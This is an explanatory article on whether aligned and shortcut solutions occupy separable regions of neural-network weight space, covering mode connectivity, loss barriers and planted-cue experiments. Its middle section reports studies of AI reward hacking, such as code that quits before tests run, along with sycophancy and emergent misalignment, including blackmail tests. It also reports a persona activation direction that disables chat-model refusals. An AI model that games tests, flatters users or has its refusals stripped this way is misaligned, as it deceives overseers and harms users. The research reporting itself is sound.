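# Do aligned and shortcut solutions sit in separable regions of weight space?

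## What it would mean for two kinds of solution to be separable

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimiser, usually some version of gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so each point in it is one full setting of the weights. Every point has a training loss, much as every point on a map has a height, and a solution is a point where the loss is low.

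Many settings of the weights reach low training loss, and they need not implement the same rule. A network that names animals in photographs can recognize a cow by its shape or, if all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, by the grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for rules like the grass one, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real use. A shortcut solution is a setting of the weights that scores well in training by using such a rule, while an aligned solution scores well by using the rule the designers intended.

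Aligned and shortcut solutions may have exactly the same training loss. If they nevertheless sit in different regions of weight space, a developer could check which region a finished model is in, or move a bad one into the other region, without first devising a test that would expose the shortcut. Much depends on what "separable" means, though, and a model with two weights is enough to show why.

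### A model with two weights

Let the label y be +1 or −1, each half of the time. Every input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and in the training data both always equal y. The designers want the model to use x₁. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is the average squared difference between that output and y.

Since x₁ and x₂ both equal y in training, the output is (w₁ + w₂)y and the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 therefore has zero loss. This line includes the intended rule (1, 0), the pure shortcut (0, 1), and every mixture of them.

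If x₂ is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the label, the error for one example on the line is w₂(x₂ − y). Half the time x₂ equals y and the error is zero. Otherwise they differ by 2 and the squared error is 4w₂², so the average squared error is 2w₂².

| w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Squared error, x₂ randomised | Accuracy of the output's sign, x₂ randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
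| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% (ties count as errors) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.125 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

The training loss has no border anywhere on the line. The squared error rises smoothly, so saying where the aligned solutions end requires choosing a threshold, such as 0.1, 0.5 or whatever error is tolerable in the application. Accuracy jumps at the midpoint, but only because measuring it involves rounding the output to +1 or −1, which discards how far the output was from the cutoff.

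Gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches the midpoint of the line, because both weights always get the same update. If the features differ in size, the larger one gets more weight. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a similar model with one core feature and several shortcut features of different magnitudes. On noiseless data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (a standard loss for classification) tends towards weights proportional to the magnitudes. Each feature's contribution to the output is then proportional to its magnitude squared, so a shortcut feature twice the size of the core feature contributes four times as much.

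The training data also can't determine which feature to trust. Alavi notes, citing earlier work, that two causal models can generate the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. In the example, swapping the names x₁ and x₂ leaves the data unchanged. Whether a point is a shortcut solution depends on the weights, what was intended, and a second test.

A few counterexamples in training would raise the loss at the shortcut without creating a barrier between it and the intended rule. If x₂ contradicts the label in one example out of a hundred, the training loss along the line becomes 0.04w₂², which rises steadily from 0 at the intended rule to 0.04 at the shortcut.

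### Barriers and basins

Researchers who compare two large models often look for the hump. They take two settings of the weights, A and B, compute the loss L at points along the straight line between them, and measure how far it rises. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives the usual definition of this loss barrier:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)A + λB), minus ½(L(A) + L(B))

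Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier is close to zero. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and adds a version for accuracy, which compares the lowest accuracy on the line with the average accuracy of its ends. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses a common variant that subtracts (1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B), the corresponding mixture of the two end losses. The paper counts a pair as connected when the barrier is below a threshold, typically the noise in measuring the loss.

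The formulas agree when both ends have the same loss, which Crisostomi's definition assumes approximately. Otherwise they can differ. On the line of the two-weight model, the training barrier is zero by either formula. If we instead measure squared error with x₂ randomised along the same line, averaging the ends gives a barrier of 2 − ½(0 + 2) = 1, even though no point on the line has a higher error than the shortcut itself. The mixture formula gives 0, because the curve 2w₂² lies below the straight line that joins its ends. A barrier in a score other than the training loss is hard to interpret without the whole curve.

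Barriers also depend on how a network encodes its function. If the same model has two layers, its output becomes u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. The intended rule now has u₁ = v₁ = 1 and the other two weights at zero, while the shortcut has u₂ = v₂ = 1 and the others at zero. Both solutions compute the same functions as before, but there is now a barrier between them. Halfway along the straight line connecting them, all four weights are 0.5, so the output is 0.5y and the training loss is 0.25.

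A curved path avoids it. Let u₁ = v₁ = cos t and u₂ = v₂ = sin t. As t goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the output stays at (cos²t + sin²t)y = y and the loss stays at zero. Two solutions are mode-connected if such a path, straight or curved, joins them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines this to mean that the loss at each point on the path is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the losses at its ends.

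The barrier also depends on how far apart the two models are. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives an approximation for two models that branched from a common point and are still close together. At the midpoint of the line between them, the barrier is about one eighth of the curvature times the squared distance, where curvature is the second derivative of the loss along the line, averaged over the two ends. At the same curvature, halving the distance reduces the barrier to a quarter. So a short training run that hardly moves the weights will show almost no barrier unless the curvature is large, even if the run changed the model's behaviour substantially.

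A basin is a region of weight space in which a particular score stays good, so the score has to be specified. In the two-weight model, the basin for a training loss below 0.01 is the infinite strip where w₁ + w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and it contains both the intended rule and the shortcut. When x₂ is randomised, the squared error is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², so the basin for an error below 0.1 is a disc of radius about 0.32 around the intended rule. The shortcut is well outside this disc.

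### Weight differences, adapters and activations

Much of the evidence comes from language models trained in more than one stage. A developer first trains a base model on a large body of text, then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The weight difference, or task vector, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. It has one number for each weight, so researchers can scale it, add it to another model or subtract it.

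The weights in a layer form a matrix, and so does the difference between two sets of weights. Singular value decomposition splits that difference into a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output with a certain strength. These are the singular directions of the weight difference, ranked by strength. A few of them often account for most of the change. In Crisostomi's work on image models, keeping only the strongest directions cut the storage for a set of weight differences by a factor equal to the number of tasks, while preserving 99% of the accuracy.

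Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the rank of the weight change from the start. It freezes the original matrix and trains the change as a product of two thin matrices, so the change has at most r singular directions, where r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, rank 64 means about 524,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used rank 64 to fine-tune a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Because LoRA imposes this limit whatever the training data contains, the low rank of a LoRA weight difference is not evidence of a shortcut.

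Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed. Researchers look for meaningful directions in activations too. These are not directions in weight space, although changing the weights can add or remove a direction in the activations.

### Five senses of "separable"

With these terms in hand, the claim that aligned and shortcut solutions are separable can mean at least five things.

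1. *No low-loss path.* Every route from one to the other, however curved, passes through high loss.
2. *A straight-line barrier.* The loss rises on the straight line between them, whether or not a curve gets round the rise.
3. *A direction of its own.* Some direction or subspace (a set of directions and their combinations) carries the behaviour and nothing else, so that moving along it changes the behaviour and leaves the network's other abilities alone.
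4. *A surrounding neighbourhood.* The behaviour survives changes to the weights up to a certain size.
5. *A label from the weights.* A rule that someone has fitted on models of known behaviour also classifies unseen models correctly, from their weights alone.

In the two-weight model, a zero-loss path connects the two rules, so no loss barrier separates them. They are still separable in other senses. Moving in the direction (−1, +1) changes the reliance on x₂ without changing the training loss, a disc of good behaviour surrounds the intended rule, and "w₂ above 0.5" is a valid label. The two-layer version has a loss barrier on the straight line between the rules, but a zero-loss path still connects them.

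Two solutions can also be separable in the strictest geometric sense, with no low-loss path between them, and still behave identically. If we shrink the network to a single hidden unit, its output is u·v·x₁, and the settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute the intended rule. Any path between them must take u through zero, where the output is zero and the training loss is 1.

Something similar happens on the straight line between trained networks. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers on a problem from number theory, telling elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. Every pair of models agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves, but every pair also had a barrier, measured as one minus the lowest accuracy on the line. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. Konda did not first reorder one model's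 neurons to line up with the other's, and reordering neurons can move a network a long way through weight space without changing what it computes. The barriers are therefore unsurprising, and a raw barrier is poor evidence that two models follow different rules.

"A direction of its own" is probably the easiest of the five to overstate, because of the words "and nothing else". Suppose the two-weight model has a second task, for which x₂ is the right feature, and it uses the same w₂ for both tasks. Setting w₂ to zero would remove the shortcut but also ruin performance on the second task.

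Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent either. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared two directions in the activations of chat models, one for refusing harmful requests and one for a compliant persona. The cosine between them was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. Adding the persona direction to Llama's activations cut its refusals on 313 forbidden prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the resulting answers were degenerate, so the model did not simply switch to compliance. Removing the persona direction again at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. The two directions are distinct, but the persona direction still controls whether the refusal direction has any effect. This evidence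 is about activations, but someone who finds two perpendicular directions in the weights could also wrongly assume that they are independent.

The intended behaviour can have a wide neighbourhood under random changes to the weights but a narrow one under changes chosen to bring in the shortcut. Suppose a network has a million weights and only one of them, w₂, governs the shortcut. A random change of length 1 is spread over all the weights and shifts w₂ by about 0.001. A change of the same length aimed at w₂ shifts it by 1, which is enough to bring in the shortcut at full strength.

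A rule that labels models from their weights can give correct labels by measuring something other than the type of solution. If all the shortcut models in a collection happen to come from runs with a high learning rate, their weights may be larger on average. A rule that measures weight size will then sort the collection correctly, but it would mislabel an aligned model trained in the same way. A rule that checks a specific weight, such as w₂, also fails if the unit that reads x₂ sits in a different place in every network.

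### Four stand-ins for "shortcut"

Experimenters can test separability only on models whose learned rule they know. They have mostly used four kinds: image classifiers with a planted cue, models that hack their reward, language models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and language models that misbehave broadly. Only some of these models have learned shortcuts in the strict sense.

The planted cue fits the definition best. Lubana and colleagues, for instance, add a small box to each training picture in a position that depends on the label, so a network can fit the same data by reading the box or by recognising the object. Moving the box then shows which one the network uses.

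The counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a reward for its actions, is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the gap between the true objective and the proxy that training rewards. A proxy can give different behaviours the same score. In the paper's example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might earn equal reward, like solutions along the flat line in the two-weight model. Some experiments remove this tie. Jose and Stastny train on 103 coding problems whose test cases are deliberately wrong, so that honest code fails and a hack, such as quitting the program before the tests run, succeeds. Because the intended behaviour scores poorly there, the experiment does not have two equally good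 solutions to separate.

Loss of refusals is a matter of safety. Researchers usually take a model that declines harmful requests and fine-tune it until it stops declining. The models before and after fine-tuning have been trained on different data, so they are not two ways of fitting the same training signal. The unsafe model also need not be pursuing a goal of its own, since it may just be doing what its user asks.

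"Misaligned" is a broader term that describes how a model acts across many situations, including ones where nobody asked for harm. The standard laboratory example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The model may fit its fine-tuning data exactly as the people who wrote the data intended, but they did not plan how far the behaviour would spread.

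A model can have one of these faults without another. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models that learned to hack also became more misaligned on tests that gave them chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. When the training prompt included the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models still learned to hack but scored about as well on those tests as models that had never hacked. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by another group that found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models it tried, so the result may not hold everywhere. Where it does, the weight directions for hacking and misalignment must be different, even if the two faults appear together in ordinary training.

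The faults also respond differently to the same treatment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned language models to have one fault each, then trained them to produce the same activations on a prompt with a misleading cue as on a clean version of it. Averaged over 20 runs per fault, the rate of reward hacking fell by 55.2 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17.2, while sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer, rose by 18.8. The training had no clear effect on models that relied on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews, the fault most similar to the planted image cue. Africa and Mani suspect that reward hacking is a brittle collection of tricks while sycophancy is one stable habit. They measured behaviour and not positions in weight space, so the faults could still share a common geometry. But the different responses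 make it risky to assume that because a barrier separates two image classifiers, one also separates an honest language model from one that hacks its reward.

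## What theory says about connected solutions

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues found bent paths of nearly constant low loss between networks that shared an architecture but were trained from different random starting weights. The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a barrier of higher loss, which had suggested that each network sat at the bottom of its own valley. Draxler's group placed extra points along the straight line and trained them until the whole chain had low loss. Garipov's group needed only simple curves, such as two straight segments joined at one bend. To find the bend, they froze both ends, picked a random spot on the path at each training step, and moved the bend to lower the loss there.

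Those networks were image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built similar paths for a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and for a small model that matches photographs to captions. Their method moves one network a short way towards the other, retrains it, and repeats. Some layers stopped slightly short, so these paths end near the second network rather than at it.

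A path found by search connects only one pair of networks, and the researchers did not choose pairs that had learned different rules. We need a theorem to tell whether a shortcut solution and an intended one must be connected.

### Why very wide networks are connected

The main theorem is about sublevel sets. The sublevel set for a loss of 0.1 contains every setting of the weights with a training loss of at most 0.1. It is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside the set.

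Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that every sublevel set is connected under these conditions, where N is the number of training examples:

- The network is fully connected, and its first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons.
- From the second layer on, each layer is narrower than the one before.
- The loss is convex in the network's output, as squared error and cross-entropy are.
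- The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted input, always increases and reaches every value. Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs alone and shrinks negative ones, qualifies.

The ordinary ReLU turns negative inputs into zero, so it fails the last condition. For ReLU networks, the proof requires 2N neurons in every hidden layer. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) later reduced the requirement for leaky ReLU from 2N to N + 1.

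A neuron's responses to the N training examples form a list of N numbers, so in a layer of N + 1 neurons, at least one list must be a weighted sum of the others. We can therefore move that neuron's outgoing weights onto the others, in the proportions given by that sum, without changing the output on any training example. Nothing downstream then depends on the neuron, so we can change its incoming weights to match those of a neuron in the target network. We then free another neuron and repeat until the first layers are identical. In a two-layer network, only the outgoing weights still differ. The output is linear in them and the loss is convex, so we can complete the path with a straight line along which the loss never rises above its value at the higher endpoint.

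In the two-layer model with output u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, the same trick gives a second zero-loss path between the two rules, this time made of straight segments. The path starts at the intended rule, where u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0. First, u₂ rises to 1, which doesn't change the output because v₂ is zero. Then v₁ falls to 0 while v₂ rises to 1 at the same rate. The output stays at y throughout this step because x₁ and x₂ are equal in training. Finally, u₁ falls to 0, which gives the shortcut.

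Nguyen's proof does not depend on which rule either network uses. This makes it relevant to a proposition by Lubana and colleagues that networks with different mechanisms are connected if they have enough spare capacity. They define two models as sharing a mechanism if both are unharmed by the same changes to the input, such as a randomised background. A commenter on the forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* objected that their proof fails because the work behind it assumes there is only one solution, up to a reordering of neurons.

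The objection is right about the part of the proof that relies on *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021). In that paper, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues start from the smallest network that can reach zero loss and assume that its zero-loss points are all reorderings of one another. They show that adding one neuron per layer then joins these points into a single connected set. A task that both a shortcut and an intended rule can solve may well break that assumption. But Lubana and colleagues also cite Nguyen's 2019 theorem, and the reader later concluded that it does prove the claim for networks with two hidden neurons per training example. This is correct for leaky ReLU networks if those neurons are in the first hidden layer. The 2021 improvement to Nguyen's theorem lowers the requirement to about one neuron per example.

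### What the width condition means for language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each token it predicts is roughly one training example. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, cite a common recommendation of about 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio, a layer with N + 1 neurons would have about 20 times as many neurons as the whole model has weights. Every neuron needs at least one weight, so no model trained at that ratio can meet the condition, however large it is. The theorem also assumes a plain fully connected network, whereas transformers, the standard architecture for language models, have attention layers and connections that skip layers. Nguyen notes that the 2019 results don't directly cover even the convolutional image networks in which Garipov's and Draxler's groups found their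 paths.

The numbers are less discouraging for fine-tuning, which may use only a few hundred short answers. But a path with low loss on those answers could still destroy what the model learned before fine-tuning. To rule that out, N would have to count examples of every ability worth keeping.

None of this shows that language models have disconnected solutions, because the width condition is sufficient for connectedness and other proofs don't require it. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of results that rely on dropout stability, meaning that a network still works after losing many of its neurons. Two dropout-stable ReLU networks have a low-loss path made of straight segments between them, and wider networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a small batch of examples at each step) tend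 to be more stable. Researchers can test a trained network for dropout stability without counting training examples.

*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) gives an upper bound on how much the loss must rise along the best path between two solutions. It covers networks with one hidden layer, limits on the incoming weights and a penalty on the outgoing ones. If both solutions are below a fixed loss level, the rise above that level shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n−1)), up to a constant, where m is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many neurons with 3 inputs, and about a thousand times as many with 11. The actual rise may be far smaller than the bound. In a small experiment on 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 neurons, the loss rose by no more than 0.000017 along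 the best paths.

### Reordering neurons

The hidden neurons in a layer have no natural order. If we swap two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function from a different point in weight space. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) counts (n!)^k such orderings for k hidden layers of n neurons each. For two layers of ten neurons, that is about 13 trillion.

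A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show what this does to barriers. It computes

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x,

so its incoming weights are (1, −1) and its outgoing weights are also (1, −1). Swapping the neurons gives (−1, 1) in both layers and the same function. Halfway between the two networks every weight is 0, and so is the output. At a fraction λ of the way along the line, the output is (1 − 2λ)²x. If the training inputs are +1 and −1, the mean squared error climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. A barrier of 1 is as bad as a network that ignores its input, yet the two ends are the same function.

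Even a curved path cannot avoid the barrier entirely. One neuron has to respond to +1 and the other to −1, so each neuron's incoming weight must pass through zero for them to trade places. When either weight is zero, the network outputs 0 for at least one of the two inputs, and the mean squared error is at least 0.5. Adding a third, idle neuron removes the barrier. It copies the first neuron and takes over its outgoing weight, which frees the first neuron to replace the second in the same way. The second neuron can then replace the third, which completes the swap.

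In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that essentially all the barriers between ordinary trained networks come from differences in how their neurons are ordered. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this conjecture as the claim that, if the network is wide enough, any two solutions found by SGD will, with high probability, have a near-zero barrier between them after the neurons of one are suitably reordered.

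There are too many orderings to try them all, so researchers use matching algorithms. The best known come from *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues. One of them, weight matching, reorders one network's neurons to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's, measured by dot product. Others compare the neurons' activations on data. Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero barrier between image classifiers, but Kiss and colleagues point out that they did so only with layer normalisation (a step that rescales each layer's activations) and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Kiss and colleagues still found large barriers after matching networks at one or two times the usual width.

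Sonthalia and colleagues also found barriers, and proposed a weaker conjecture. It says that most pairs of solutions may have a barrier between them, but that some special solution, a star model, can be joined to each of the others by a straight line with no barrier, once the other solution's neurons have been reordered to match it. Mathematicians call a set with such a point a star domain. To look for a star model, they took 50 trained networks and repeatedly chose one at random, picked a random point on the line from it to the candidate, and adjusted the candidate to lower the loss there. They then measured the barriers between the resulting model and networks not used in the search. Some of the harder tests used fewer than 50 networks.

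| Data and network | Barrier between two matched networks | Barrier from star model to an unseen network | Star model's own training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.383 | 0.078 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Adam optimiser | 1.368 | 0.335 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2.905 | 0.756 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 6.920 | 3.735 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5.948 | 2.794 | 1.380 |

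The barriers on the harder datasets are large. On ImageNet, adding the barrier to the ordinary networks' own loss of 0.711 gives a peak of about 6.7, close to the 6.9 of a network that assigns equal probability to all 1,000 classes. Barriers to the star models are lower, but on the harder tasks the star models are not really solutions. On ImageNet the star model's loss is almost twice that of an ordinary network, and because the barrier formula subtracts the losses at the endpoints, this high loss makes the star model's barriers look smaller. The only proof of the conjecture covers two-layer linear networks. In the experiments, widening the networks also lowered the barriers, which at eight times the normal width were about 0.012 between ordinary networks and 0.004 to the star model.

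All these networks learned from the same data in the same way, so they probably follow similar rules, yet many still have high barriers between them after matching. A barrier between an aligned network and a shortcut network therefore means little unless it is compared with the barrier between two networks that follow the same rule.

### Symmetries beyond reordering

Reordering neurons is a discrete change, but weights also have continuous symmetries. Zhao and colleagues use these to show that the zero-loss set of a linear network with l layers of square, invertible matrices has 2^(l−1) separate pieces. Each of the l − 1 places between layers allows an invertible change of coordinates, whose determinant can be positive or negative. A continuous path can't change that sign without the determinant passing through zero, so each combination of signs gives a separate piece. Swapping two neurons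 flips the sign, so if each layer has at least two neurons, reordering can bring any two solutions into the same piece.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the barrier on a straight line between two solutions can be arbitrarily high even when both lie in the same connected piece. For example, the network u·v·x₁ computes the same function at u = v = 1 as at u = 100 and v = 0.01, and a smooth zero-loss curve joins the two points. But halfway along the straight line between them, uv is about 25.5, so the squared error is about 600. Ordinary training would rarely produce such lopsided weights.

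Transformers have many more symmetries. An attention head, the part that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, uses its query and key matrices only through their product. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix therefore has no effect if the key matrix is adjusted to cancel that change in the product. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, can also be rotated as a whole, as long as each layer's weights undo the rotation on input and reapply it on output.

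Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, match transformers by using these symmetries together. They transform both models, whereas earlier methods held one fixed, and use gradient descent to choose the continuous transformations that give the lowest loss along the line between the two models. The transformations don't change what either model computes. For language models with 160 million parameters, the barrier on Wikipedia text was close to zero, while models with billions of parameters still had small barriers. For a large image transformer, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% along the whole line.

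Zhang and colleagues measured how much a bend in the path between two models lowers the barrier. They trained pairs of 30-million-parameter language models on five text collections and matched the models in each pair. For pairs trained with AdamW, the standard optimiser for large models, the straight-line barriers ranged from 0.26 to 0.45. With one trained bend in the path, they fell to between 0.04 and 0.06. Most of the barrier that remained after matching was therefore due to the path being straight. However, the point at the bend is a newly trained model, so the result does not mean that averaging the two original models would work.

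*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) examines a kind of symmetry that a study of shortcuts must not remove: changes to the weights that leave the output almost unchanged on the inputs a layer actually receives but may alter it elsewhere. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel may recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. Swapping w₁ and w₂ in the two-weight model is another such change. It leaves the model's outputs on the training data the same but turns the intended rule into the shortcut. A matching method that allowed such swaps would count the two rules as the same solution.

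### When the zero-loss set splits

At smaller widths, two different rules can fit the data with no low-loss path between them. Nguyen's 2021 paper proves that a two-layer network with N or fewer neurons can have disconnected solutions. Swapping two neurons flips the sign of a determinant that cannot be zero anywhere on a zero-loss path. However, the two solutions compute the same function, and the proof requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons.

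Zhang and colleagues give a construction that can separate different functions. In a simple case, there are four training inputs, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all with the label 1. Both |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂| fit them exactly, and a network with two ReLU neurons can compute either. On the new input (1, 1), the first function gives 2 and the second gives 0. Each neuron can respond to only one input from each opposite pair, so to fit the data, the two neurons must respond to different inputs in every pair. To get from one function to the other, a neuron has to switch inputs in one of the pairs. During the switch, there is a point where it responds to neither input, so the network outputs 0 on at least one of them. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, it must therefore reach at least ½ somewhere on every path between the two functions.

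If the designers intended |x₁ + x₂|, then |x₁ − x₂| is a shortcut with no low-loss path to the aligned solution. But with four neurons such a path exists, because the network can represent both functions at once and gradually shift its outgoing weights from one to the other.

Zhang and colleagues show that the choice of optimiser can determine which piece of the zero-loss set a network ends up in. If AdamW converges, no single weight exceeds a limit set by weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights during training. Muon, a newer optimiser, instead limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. In a network with two neurons and suitably chosen data and weight decay, the solutions within AdamW's limit and those within Muon's lie in different pieces of the zero-loss set, and any path between them again reaches a loss of at least ½. In a sufficiently wide two-layer network, the solutions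 allowed by each optimiser form a connected set, and both sets lie inside a single connected zero-loss region.

The language-model experiment looks more like the wide case. Zhang and colleagues connected a 50-million-parameter model trained with AdamW to another trained with Muon by a path on which the measured loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. The singular values changed steadily along the path, and the stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over its singular directions, rose from 60.6 at the AdamW end to 139.9 at the Muon end. The optimiser can be identified from the weights here even though no substantial barrier separates the two models.

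### What remains possible in each sense

Complete separation, with no low-loss path between solutions, is impossible in a fully connected network that meets Nguyen's conditions. A related theorem in the 2019 paper is more encouraging for anyone trying to repair a model. If one hidden layer has at least N neurons and each later layer is narrower than the one before, a path leads from any point in weight space to near-minimal loss without the loss ever rising. So if developers add counterexamples that expose a shortcut, and the layer is wide enough for the enlarged dataset, such a path leads from the shortcut to weights that fit the new examples too. Nguyen warns that gradient descent may not find it. Complete separation does occur in small networks. No theorem covered here determines whether it occurs in large transformers, but the paths found between ordinary language models make it look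 unlikely.

A barrier can occur on the straight line between two networks of any width if their neurons are not matched. Whether a barrier remains after matching when the networks follow different rules is an empirical question, which experiments with planted shortcuts test directly.

The theorems don't establish whether a behaviour has its own direction in weight space. The symmetries limit how such a direction could be reused, since a direction found in one model generally has no meaning in an independently trained model until someone matches the two models' neurons. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same neurons in the same places, so comparing their weight differences is much more reasonable.

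An aligned solution can have a neighbourhood in which the network behaves well even if a low-loss path connects that solution to the shortcut, as the disc in the two-weight model shows. The size of that neighbourhood depends on how the network encodes its function. Adding 0.01 to v changes the output by 1% when u = v = 1 but doubles it when u = 100 and v = 0.01, although both settings encode the same function.

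The weights determine everything a network does, so in principle they are enough to label it as aligned or shortcut, for example by running it on inputs that expose the shortcut. A more useful method would work without those inputs, and it would have to give the same label however the network's neurons are reordered. Singular values meet the second requirement, because reordering or rotating a matrix leaves them unchanged. Theory does not establish whether singular values, or any other summary of the weights, carry information about which rule a model has learned.

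## Experiments that plant a shortcut in image classifiers

To test whether a barrier separates an intended rule from a shortcut, researchers need pairs of networks that follow known rules. Lubana and colleagues made such pairs by adding an artificial cue to standard image datasets. A network trained on the altered images tends to rely on the cue, while one trained on the originals, which lack the cue, has to recognise the pictured object.

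### The cues and the four tests

Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to a chosen share of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. The position of the box depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. For a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, using one type of item for each class.

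They trained two kinds of convolutional network, VGG-13 and ResNet-18. Networks tend to pick up the simplest feature that predicts the label, and a box in a fixed place is much simpler than the shape of a cat. Four versions of the test images then showed which feature a network was using:

| Test images | Change | Network that follows only the cue | Network that ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
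| Cue present | None | Accurate | Accurate |
| Cue absent | The cue is missing | Near chance | Accurate |
| Cue randomised | The cue no longer matches the class | Near chance | Accurate |
| Image randomised | Another photograph replaces the original, but the cue stays | Picks the class the cue indicates | Near chance |

Each change is an intervention on one factor behind the image while the others stay fixed. Lubana and colleagues call a network invariant to an intervention if the intervention leaves its average loss unchanged. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

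This definition is yes-or-no, but reliance on a feature comes in degrees. In the two-weight model, the mixtures (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) count as mechanistically similar because each is sensitive to both features. Yet only the first still classifies every example correctly when x₂ is randomised. The definition suits the planted cues better, because a cue-trained network mostly follows the cue when it conflicts with the photograph.

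Lubana and colleagues also argue that testing interventions one at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to each of two interventions must be invariant to both at once. Their proof assumes that the network's output stays the same on every input, but their definition of invariance only requires the average loss on a dataset to stay the same. Suppose a network takes a majority vote of three features that all predict the label. Randomising any one of them leaves the vote correct, but randomising two makes it wrong a quarter of the time. A network with a backup shortcut could therefore pass every test that applies one intervention at a time.

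### Between a cue-using and a cue-ignoring network

A network trained without the box still classifies boxed images well, since the box doesn't disturb it. Both kinds of network are therefore solutions for the boxed data, and we can ask what lies between them. Lubana and colleagues tried the straight line, the straight line after matching the networks' neurons by their activations, and a quadratic curve:

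(1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B

Here A and B are the weights of the two networks, t runs from 0 to 1, and C is a third set of weights, trained the same way as the bend in Garipov's paths.

Low-loss curves connected the two kinds of network with both architectures and on all three datasets, so these pairs are not separable in the sense of having no low-loss path between them. They are still separable in the straight-line sense, because the straight lines between them crossed barriers both before and after matching.

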